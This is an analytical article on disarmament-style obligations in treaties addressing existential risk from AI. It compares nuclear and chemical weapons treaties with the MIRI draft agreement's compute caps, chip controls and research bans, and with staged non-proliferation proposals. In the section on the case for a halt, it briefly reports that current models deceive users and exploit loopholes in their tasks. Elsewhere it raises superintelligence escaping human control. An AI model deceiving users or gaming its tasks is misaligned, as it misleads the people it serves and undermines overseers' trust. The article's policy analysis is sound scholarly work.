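# Disarmament-style obligations in treaties on existential risks from emerging technologies

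## What counts as a disarmament-style obligation

A disarmament-style obligation is a treaty duty that requires a state to reduce, destroy, stop using or negotiate the end of a dangerous capability it already has. Governments accepted such duties for battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and later for chemical weapons and nuclear missiles. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed comparable duties for artificial intelligence (AI) because they think it may come to pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

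That definition leaves out a lot of harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, engineered pandemics and police states. They worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which might permanently disempower humanity. Nobody has built such a system, and estimates of the danger rest on opinion. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

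### Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation

Diplomats have three older terms for agreements about weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or capabilities, which may leave large holdings in place. In *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* (2026), NATO treats arms control as the broadest of the three and includes agreements that only make armed forces more transparent to one another. Disarmament means eliminating some weapons or a whole category of them. Non-proliferation means measures to stop more states or groups from acquiring a capability.

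"Disarmament" is the most troublesome of these terms. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, points out that it refers both to a process of reduction and to the end state in which the weapon is gone, and that people use it for competing purposes. For example, NATO can report cutting the nuclear weapons stationed in Europe by more than 90% since the height of the Cold War, which is disarmament as a process, while declaring that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

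The American and Russian arsenals illustrate the difference between arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament. New START, an arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those on missiles plus a nominal one for each heavy bomber. It did not limit warheads in storage (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*, 2026). The non-proliferation rules in Articles I and II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* bar nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and bar other members from acquiring them (text from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). A country could follow both sets of rules and still keep thousands of warheads in storage. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research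 Institute (SIPRI), puts the world's usable stockpiles at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, with around 83% held by Russia and the United States, or roughly 4,000 each. Disarmament would reduce these stockpiles, eventually to zero.

A possessor state is one that already has the weapon or capability a treaty concerns. The NPT's term "nuclear-weapon State" is narrower, covering only states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. It excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, four of the nine nuclear-armed countries on SIPRI's list. An AI treaty that listed the leading states as of a fixed date would probably become outdated in the same way much sooner, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China, the next closest state, at around seven months.

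A treaty binds only the states that join it, whichever states it describes. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. A treaty rule can also become customary law that binds outsiders, but that is a separate and slower route. States that do join must perform the treaty in good faith under Article 26, and they may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A hundred countries without a weapon can therefore outlaw it among themselves, but their treaty does not bind the countries that have the weapon until those countries join.

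### Five kinds of undertaking

Possessor states have agreed to five kinds of obligation. The weakest as written is a duty to negotiate. In Article VI of the NPT, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline for eliminating any warheads.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to destroy their chemical weapons by a deadline. Under *Article IV*, as published by the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, destruction "shall finish not later than 10 years after entry into force of this Convention". Each state must begin within two years. It files a plan before every annual destruction period and a declaration after it, and inspectors have access to the stores and destruction plants throughout. Within 30 days of finishing, the state certifies that it has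 destroyed all its chemical weapons.

A cap below present holdings requires a state to give up some of its weapons, but not all of them. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, Article II obliged the United States and Russia each to "reduce and limit" their forces to no more than 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers within seven years. The previous treaty had allowed 2,200 warheads. Each government chose which weapons to cut.

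A duty to close or convert production facilities exists because stocks could otherwise be rebuilt. Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) requires each party to "cease immediately all activity" at its chemical weapons plants, except the work of closing them, and forbids new ones. The owner must then destroy or convert the plant. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Information About the Convention*, notes that a state may ask to convert a plant to peaceful purposes. This option matters for dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military, or both safe and dangerous, applications), such as computer chips.

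Finally, a duty may not take effect until some condition is met. In Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party "undertakes not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion". But the ban takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified the treaty, according to the *Text of the Treaty* from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the ban. Any one of those states can therefore delay the ban for all parties. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. In the meantime, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed the treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join.

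A treaty can also set conditions that, once met, allow its limits to loosen or end. Finke calls these relaxation conditions. They are rare. Finke reviewed a group of earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

### Promises of effort and promises of outcome

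Lawyers also sort duties by what the state has promised. An obligation of conduct is a duty to make a certain effort, such as negotiating in good faith, much as a doctor owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about a stated outcome, such as an empty stockpile by a certain date.

Whether an obligation requires a specific result determines whether anyone can tell that it was broken. If it does, an observer can compare the outcome with the treaty text. New START, for example, set numerical limits and a deadline of 5 February 2018. Both governments announced that they had met the limits by that date, and each could send inspectors at short notice to count the warheads on any one of the other's missiles it chose.

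When an obligation concerns conduct, an observer has to judge how hard a government tried, and often what it intended. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, quoted in SIPRI's release, sees growing evidence that the nuclear-weapon states are sidelining or abandoning their disarmament commitments. NATO, three of whose members have nuclear weapons, affirms its members' strong commitment to implementing the NPT in full, including Article VI. Article VI gives no figure or date that would settle this disagreement. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, a chapter of legal analysis, describes the nature and exact scope of the duties as uncertain.

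| Undertaking | Type | What an accuser would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the weapon's end | Conduct | The state did not try in good faith |
| Destroy by a date | Result | Stock remained after the deadline |
| Cap below present holdings | Result | The count exceeded the cap under the treaty's own counting rules |
| Close or convert production | Result | A plant kept producing, or a new one appeared |
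| Duty that starts on a condition | Usually result | The condition was met, and the forbidden act came afterwards |

In practice, obligations of effort and obligations of result mix. Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention attaches a deadline to an effort, since a state with another country's chemical weapons on its soil must make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year. Outsiders can also learn little from a precise result. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although such a bomber can carry 16 to 20. A drafter who wants breaches to be visible therefore needs a number, a date and a counting rule that reflects the real danger.

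### What there is to give up in AI

A treaty on AI has no warheads to count, so it has to count something else, such as training compute. Developers train a modern AI system by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, not the rate at which the chips perform them, and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

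Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second. A real training run might achieve 40% of that rate, so a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an American one. Both figures exceed the 10^24 FLOP at which their draft agreement would prohibit new training runs.

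Chips are the closest thing to a weapon in the ordinary sense, because they are physical, expensive and specialised. A treaty could require owners to declare them, move them to monitored sites or destroy them. Data centres are the buildings that house, power and cool the chips. A state could close one or let inspectors in, but closing it may cause only a short delay, because a replacement can be built quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction to date took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a site drawing a gigawatt of power would take 12 months.

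Chip factories and their suppliers are the closest equivalent to the plants covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Giving them up would matter far more than giving up buildings because it would lengthen breakout time, the time a state needs to rush to the forbidden capability before others can respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft nonetheless lets states keep chips under monitoring to preserve the safe uses of current AI.

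Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A state could promise to delete them, but unlike a dismantled weapon, a deleted file leaves no physical remains to inspect, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. A duty to stop training runs resembles the nuclear test ban because it restricts an activity. The state keeps what past runs produced but gives up new ones.

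Research methods are the hardest item to imagine giving up, because people cannot hand over what they know, so a treaty can only forbid further work. Scher and colleagues want a ban of this kind because better methods weaken any limit on computing. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in four years (10^24 divided by 3^4), so a fixed cap would permit more capable systems every year. Finke agrees and assumes that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development.

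### Giving up what one has, and renouncing what nobody has

A ban on building superintelligence would be a renunciation, because no one has superintelligence to give up today. The United States and China would renounce it on the same terms as every other state. In the NPT, by contrast, most members renounced a weapon they did not have, while five kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament.

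But the measures that would make such a renunciation believable do affect what states already have. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the size of training runs that companies have already completed. The cap is therefore a disarmament-style obligation for a state whose companies work at that scale, because the state must stop doing something it can do, but a non-proliferation obligation for a state without that computing capacity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American technological lead, which a government may be as reluctant to give up as a stockpile.

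The evidence also differs, because inspectors checking that a state has destroyed something can start from a declared quantity and track its reduction, whereas those checking that a state has renounced something that doesn't exist yet have to look for signs of a project that may not be there.

### Where the positions divide

People who agree about the dangers of AI still disagree about whether to write disarmament-style obligations into a treaty, and most of the disagreement is about four questions. One is whether a duty to negotiate binds states at all. If it does, drafters could bring the leading states in now and leave the reductions for later talks. If it doesn't, the clause mostly gives more time to the states that already have the technology. Another question is whether states meet deadlines for destruction or let them slip once the treaty is in force.

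The third disputed point is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply with a treaty. For missiles, governments rely on inspections and on their own satellites and sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Some treaties add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. It is unclear how many of these methods would work for chips, and even less clear for weights and research.

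The remaining dispute concerns what follows a breach or a withdrawal. New START and the NPT let a party leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The test ban treaty has a similar clause with six months' notice (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty*, 2026). Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because an outside state that had acquired enough chips to match the leaders could build a data centre for them in as little as four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limits in time to stay ahead.

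## The case for a binding halt with verified reductions

Some researchers want an AI treaty to bind the leading states from the day it takes effect. They reason that artificial superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, and that the United States and China are the closest to building it. A treaty that restricted only other countries would leave the two countries most likely to build it free to do so.

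Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, have turned this reasoning into a draft agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and a shorter account by Scher and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about extinction from ASI. In that version, the drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They offer the text as an illustration and call many of its numbers guesses.

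### Why the leaders would have to stop first

A government can own a nuclear warhead for decades without using it. The NPT could therefore leave five arsenals in place and still reduce the danger by limiting how many other states had one. Supporters of a halt think ASI would be different, because the danger would begin once the system existed. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI pursue the aims people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, contrasts nuclear weapons, which are tools, with superintelligent systems, which would pursue their own objectives outside human control. If that is right, an American ASI would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

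It also follows that a treaty cannot allow exceptions. A note in *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, although four more countries acquired nuclear weapons. The drafters regard even one ASI, built by a single country outside the treaty, as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so the NPT's record would count as failure by that standard.

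The leaders have to join first because the competition is close. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly all other states by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and threatening sanctions.

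The draft depends on the leading states believing that a halt serves their own interests. Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that an arms race endangers the countries ahead in it, since they could lose control of military systems that rely on AI. He also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Someone in that position would gain little from stopping alone but a great deal from a binding promise by everyone. Abecassis, who wrote the draft with three others, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals who face an urgent common threat.

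The case for a halt depends heavily on the claim that even a careful developer could not build ASI safely. If a careful developer could, stopping it might hand the lead to a reckless one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend the claim in full. They point out that current models deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A government that accepts the 10% figure has a strong reason to act, but one that considers it a guess will want better evidence before it gives up its lead.

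### Why they would not wait

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer. No one can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for a clear sign may see it too late. Stopping before a dangerous model exists is also easier, because inspectors only have to prevent new training. Once the model exists, they would also have to police what people do with it, which requires more intrusive checks. By then, chips will also have spread to more places, some of them perhaps secret.

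They are less certain about how long a halt should last. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could run for decades, since leaders can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one. They accept that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, as some researchers hope, and if developers were much more cautious than they are now. But they doubt whether the early systems would be trustworthy enough to do the work or capable enough to finish it quickly.

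### Limits on training

Article I of the draft bans parties from developing or deploying ASI, and from permitting activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system against that definition, Scher and colleagues add a presumption that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended. An accuser then only has to prove how much computing the developer used.

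The draft sets three limits, which depend on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. Post-training then adapts the trained model, for instance to follow instructions.

- No one may carry out a new training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- No one may carry out post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement falls under this lower limit.
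- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance and may be monitored.

To get approval for a training run, a developer has to report its code, its data and the computing power it expects to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. Officials can ask for copies of the model during the run and can order a pause if its abilities worry them.

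The proposal treats limits on what models can do as preferable to limits on training compute, but it caps compute because no one can tell what a model will be able to do before training it. The cap is 10^24 FLOP because, according to the proposal, models at that scale are not yet dangerous, and a low cap leaves a margin for better methods that get more capability from each operation. The proposal describes the cap as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, but the largest developers would face a much deeper cut. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Companies training at that scale would have to cut the compute for new runs by more than a factor of ten.

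Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for a cap below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. These were real reductions, but both treaties left their members with large forces (START allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads), whereas the AI cap would leave no state able to train new models at the top of the present range. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI.

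### Control of chips and factories

States could evade the limits on training by hiding the necessary chips, so the draft covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists the chips' locations, the number of each type, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States must update it at least every 90 days.

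Under this "consolidation", as the draft calls it, owners could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands if inspectors could monitor it. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. If the United States needed to seize private chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that it could use its constitutional power to take property for public purposes and compensate the owners.

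The destruction rule applies only at the end of a chip's life and doesn't require anyone to retire a chip that still works. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. This stops owners from reporting chips as scrap and then using them elsewhere.

Chip factories may keep running if officials can track every AI chip from manufacture to installation. Otherwise, production must stop until they can. Sales of chips between members would normally get approval, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could use the machines to produce chips for years after leaving the agreement. The two governments could also cap the world's annual chip production. This cap is meant to allow for replacement and modest growth, so the total stock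 of chips need not fall.

### Limits on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better training methods could make the cap on computing less effective. It also restricts work on better AI chips, ways to manufacture them, and training methods that spread the work across many small sites. Officials would classify this research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "banned", which no member could allow, fund, teach or publish.

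Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They worry more about sudden jumps in progress than about its average pace. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could undermine the cap with little warning. A quite different approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would no longer help.

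A ban on AI research would affect the technical staff of the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced work. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would probably face the same challenge, with far more companies affected and much of the knowledge already public.

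### Government by the two leaders

The draft binds all members to the same limits but gives them unequal power. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, sets policy and appoints the head of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's proposals. Other states may suggest amendments, but an amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council agrees. A British company would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model above 10^22 FLOP, but Britain would have no vote on the rules.

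Taiwan complicates the arrangement because it produces most of the world's AI chips and could hardly join as a state alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the NPT. Taiwan isn't a party, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the NPT's inspections.

The vetoes give each leading state a reason to join, since neither could loosen the rules without the other's consent. But the training cap has to keep falling as methods improve, and either government could prevent that by withholding its consent, a problem the paper does not discuss. The head of the technical body can lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A drafter could instead have the cap fall on a schedule unless both governments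 agreed to stop it.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the limits, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the solutions would work on ASI. But these conditions appear in their discussion, while the articles leave the decision to the Council. In the online debate about *New report*, which announced the draft, one commenter responds to the complaint that the draft has no exit plan by pointing to the Council's power to change the rules. That power provides a way to decide when to lift the limits, but states asked to give up a lead may want to know the criteria beforehand.

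### How much of it is disarmament

Only some of the draft's duties count as disarmament-style obligations.

| Duty in the draft | What a leading state gives up | Disarmament-style? |
|---|---|---|
| No new training above 10^24 FLOP | Runs at a scale its companies have already reached | Yes |
| No post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Large changes to its existing models | Yes |
| No banned research | Work that its companies are doing now | Yes |
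| Register and consolidate chips | Secrecy, and some choice of location | No |
| Certify the destruction of retired chips | Only chips already out of use | Barely |
| Track chip production | Untracked production, and growth if the Council sets a limit | Only where production stops or falls |

The largest exemption would let people keep using all existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues exempt these models because developers have published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. A government could still prevent large modifications, which need many chips.

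The draft agreement would let models finished before it took effect remain legal. It was written in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building artificial superintelligence. That judgement already looks outdated. In April 2026, according to Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the draft would exempt a model like that if it were finished in time. Each month of negotiation would therefore allow more capable models to stay in use, and companies would have a reason to hurry. Drafters could avoid this by exempting only the models that existed on some earlier date.

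The other large exemption is for working chips. Scher and colleagues think dangerous training can be prevented by making sure either that nobody has the hardware or that nobody misuses it. They chose the second because it preserves useful services, such as current versions of ChatGPT. It also gives countries a reason to join, since only members could own large numbers of AI chips.

The MIRI draft acknowledges that it gives up the much longer breakout time, perhaps a decade or more, that decommissioning chips and factories would bring. It says this may not be the best balance, but it is optimistic about strong verification backed by the will to enforce it. Owners must switch off any hardware that inspectors cannot adequately check. Apart from that hardware, a leading state would keep the physical means of resuming large training runs. The draft is therefore closer to a test ban than to the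 Chemical Weapons Convention, which did away with production plants as well as stocks.

### The earlier drafts

Earlier proposals went further on hardware or on existing models. In a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a limit on the computing power used for training, lowered as methods improved. The essay did not include a draft treaty.

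*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Miotti (2023) prepared with Akash Wasil, sets a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP. Each party undertakes to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above it, for civilian or military purposes. A state would therefore have to make its companies delete or stop running existing models above the cap. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, and the parties would review the cap at least once a year.

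This is a stricter disarmament duty than anything in the MIRI draft, but the provisions for carrying it out are much weaker. Miotti gives no timetable for removing existing models and no procedure for confirming their removal. Parties report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance. A further article, on ending an AI arms race, closely follows the wording of Article VI of the NPT. States would therefore accept the prohibition at once but put off most of the means of verifying it.

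The 2023 draft would take effect 60 days after two states ratified it. That avoids the long delay of the test ban treaty, but two countries with no advanced AI could bring it into force without binding any state that would have to give something up. Scher and colleagues instead build their agreement around the two leading states. Their draft also narrows what states must give up and includes the inspection system in the text, which makes a breach much easier to establish.

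### Objections and replies

Critics can object that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this and add that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using today's models and continue research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. Officials could also permit runs above the cap for purposes like medicine or self-driving cars. The loss would be more capable general-purpose AI, which they think is too dangerous to build at present. They understate the loss somewhat, because the limits on chip research would also slow improvements that could make the permitted uses cheaper.

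Enforcing a halt might also help a repressive government, because it would put computing in a few monitored places and have officials keep track of researchers. The authors acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, since ASI built by a private company could leave one to ten people in control. They propose to limit abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

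This argument is in tension with their main one. A handful of people could rule through ASI only if it obeyed them, but the case for a halt is that nobody knows how to make it obey. Both dangers can be real, because it is uncertain how hard alignment will be. But a reader who is confident that ASI would be uncontrollable has little reason to fear such rule, and so has to weigh the surveillance only against the risk of extinction.

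The most immediate objection is that governments don't want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, and they offer a staged version for governments that aren't ready for the whole agreement. MIRI adds that the political will for many policies was missing until it suddenly appeared, sometimes after a crisis or a near miss. That is true of some policies, but those cases don't show whether the same will happen with AI.

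Proponents of a ban can point to more political support now than in mid-2025. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that a British member of parliament introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence at home and make the government seek an international ban. American lawmakers unveiled a bill for a permanent ban later that month, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, one of its sponsors, had already asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty (Zee News, *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*).

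These are proposals by individual legislators, and most of them concern something no country has. Sanders also wants a pause on advanced AI, which would affect American companies' current work. But Miotti's position has moved the other way since 2023. The bill his organisation, ControlAI, has shared with congressional offices would prohibit superintelligence while letting other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. It is easier to find support for renouncing superintelligence than for a cap that would make the largest American and Chinese developers cut their training runs to less than a tenth of their former size.

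## The case for limiting spread first and reducing later

If the leading states will not cut back now, a treaty could begin with terms they might accept. Supporters of a staged approach would first stop advanced AI from spreading to more countries and share its benefits with countries that refrain from developing it. The leading states would commit at the outset to limits that took effect later, or only when a particular danger appeared. The treaty would let the most advanced work continue for a while to get the United States and China to sign.

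### The non-proliferation bargain

The usual model is the NPT. The countries that renounced nuclear weapons also accepted inspections. In return, Article IV affirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to help one another develop it, and Article VI promised disarmament talks. Their obligations began on the day they joined, but the treaty set no deadline for disarmament.

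Diplomats once thought such a bargain impossible. Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, recalls advising the French delegation at the United Nations talks on atomic energy in the 1940s. In 1948 he and three other experts called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any country to renounce the bomb without assurance that no other country could make one. By 1986, when he wrote, 127 countries had renounced it without that assurance by joining the NPT. Many states will evidently abstain even when a few do not. It is less clear that peaceful technology persuaded them, since many had no prospect of building a bomb or relied on an ally that had one.

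### What abstaining states would get

In an AI treaty, the abstaining states would promise not to train the most capable models. In return, they could receive chips, computing time in another country's data centres, or the use of finished models. Supplying chips is risky because a country can use the same chips to run a model or to train one. Sharing model weights is also risky because the supplier cannot recall a copy. Access to a model over the internet is safer, but the supplier can cut it off.

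A country that gave up its own programme in return for chips would depend on a foreign government's policy, which can change quickly. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule on AI chip exports that divided the world into three groups and put almost no restrictions on a few close allies. A week before the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal it. A treaty that offered chips in return for abstention would need to legally oblige the supplier to keep providing them for as long as the recipient complied.

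Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. They cite a study that found treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. Leading countries could also gain, because benefit sharing may increase their portion of the world market. Rivalry need not prevent this. As AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while signing arms control agreements with each other.

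Access to AI seems to attract unlikely partners. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But a state that wants to join such a framework may still refuse to give up its own AI programme to do so.

### What the leaders would promise

Several proposals offer benefits to other countries without asking the leading countries to give up much. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) models his proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and reduce the dangers. O'Keefe argues that the United States and its democratic allies can lead in AI and use that lead to advance global security and prosperity. They would do so by regulating AI supply chains,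 according to the summary of the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). Such regulation could constrain American companies, but the plan relies on the leading countries staying ahead, so it is hard to read as a promise to give up their lead.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the American government to help other countries obtain useful AI applications so that they have less demand for advanced computing of their own (CNAS 2025). It also recommends safeguards in partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia so that neither overtakes the United States in computing. These recommendations cover the first two parts of the NPT bargain, abstention and benefits, but leave out the third, a promise by the leading states to pursue disarmament.

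Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposals that would bind the leaders more tightly. In one, by Robert Trager and others, an international organisation would certify that states meet common safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Companies would need a licence to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The leaders would have to follow the same rules as everyone else, but licensing would let them continue rather than require them to cut back.

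In the other proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. If American or Chinese companies had already reached the level reserved for the joint laboratory, they would have to stop, and their governments would have accepted a disarmament-style obligation.

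### A pause that begins on a trigger

Article VI of the NPT left disarmament, the second half of the treaty's bargain, to future negotiations. A conditional treaty would instead specify in advance what the leading states must do if a certain danger appears. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, proposed such a treaty for AI in TIME in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt all potentially unsafe AI training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

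This appeals to governments that disagree about the danger. A government that thinks uncontrollable AI is decades away would expect to give up little for a long time, while one that thinks it is close would have a commitment ready. The essay also argues that a breakthrough could shorten the remaining time to a few months, which is too little to start negotiating. Once the strongest countries had signed, each would have its own reasons to check on the others.

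The 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues turns this into a more detailed scheme, in which the pause applies to individual models. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, would set a threshold of training compute. Any model above it would undergo tests during development, and the institutes could examine its inner workings as well as its answers. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state responsible would have to pause its development. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and an international laboratory would not be exempt.

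Much of the treaty would bind the leading states before any pause, requiring them to give up some secrecy but no capability. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to audits of their security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much those customers used. Governments would track sales of chips and allow inspections of data centres.

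Whether the pause happened would depend on national institutes. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then judge American models, and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones. Each government would also be responsible for enforcing a pause on its own companies. The paper suggests that an international body could conduct inspections to reduce suspicion, but it does not let that body decide whether to pause.

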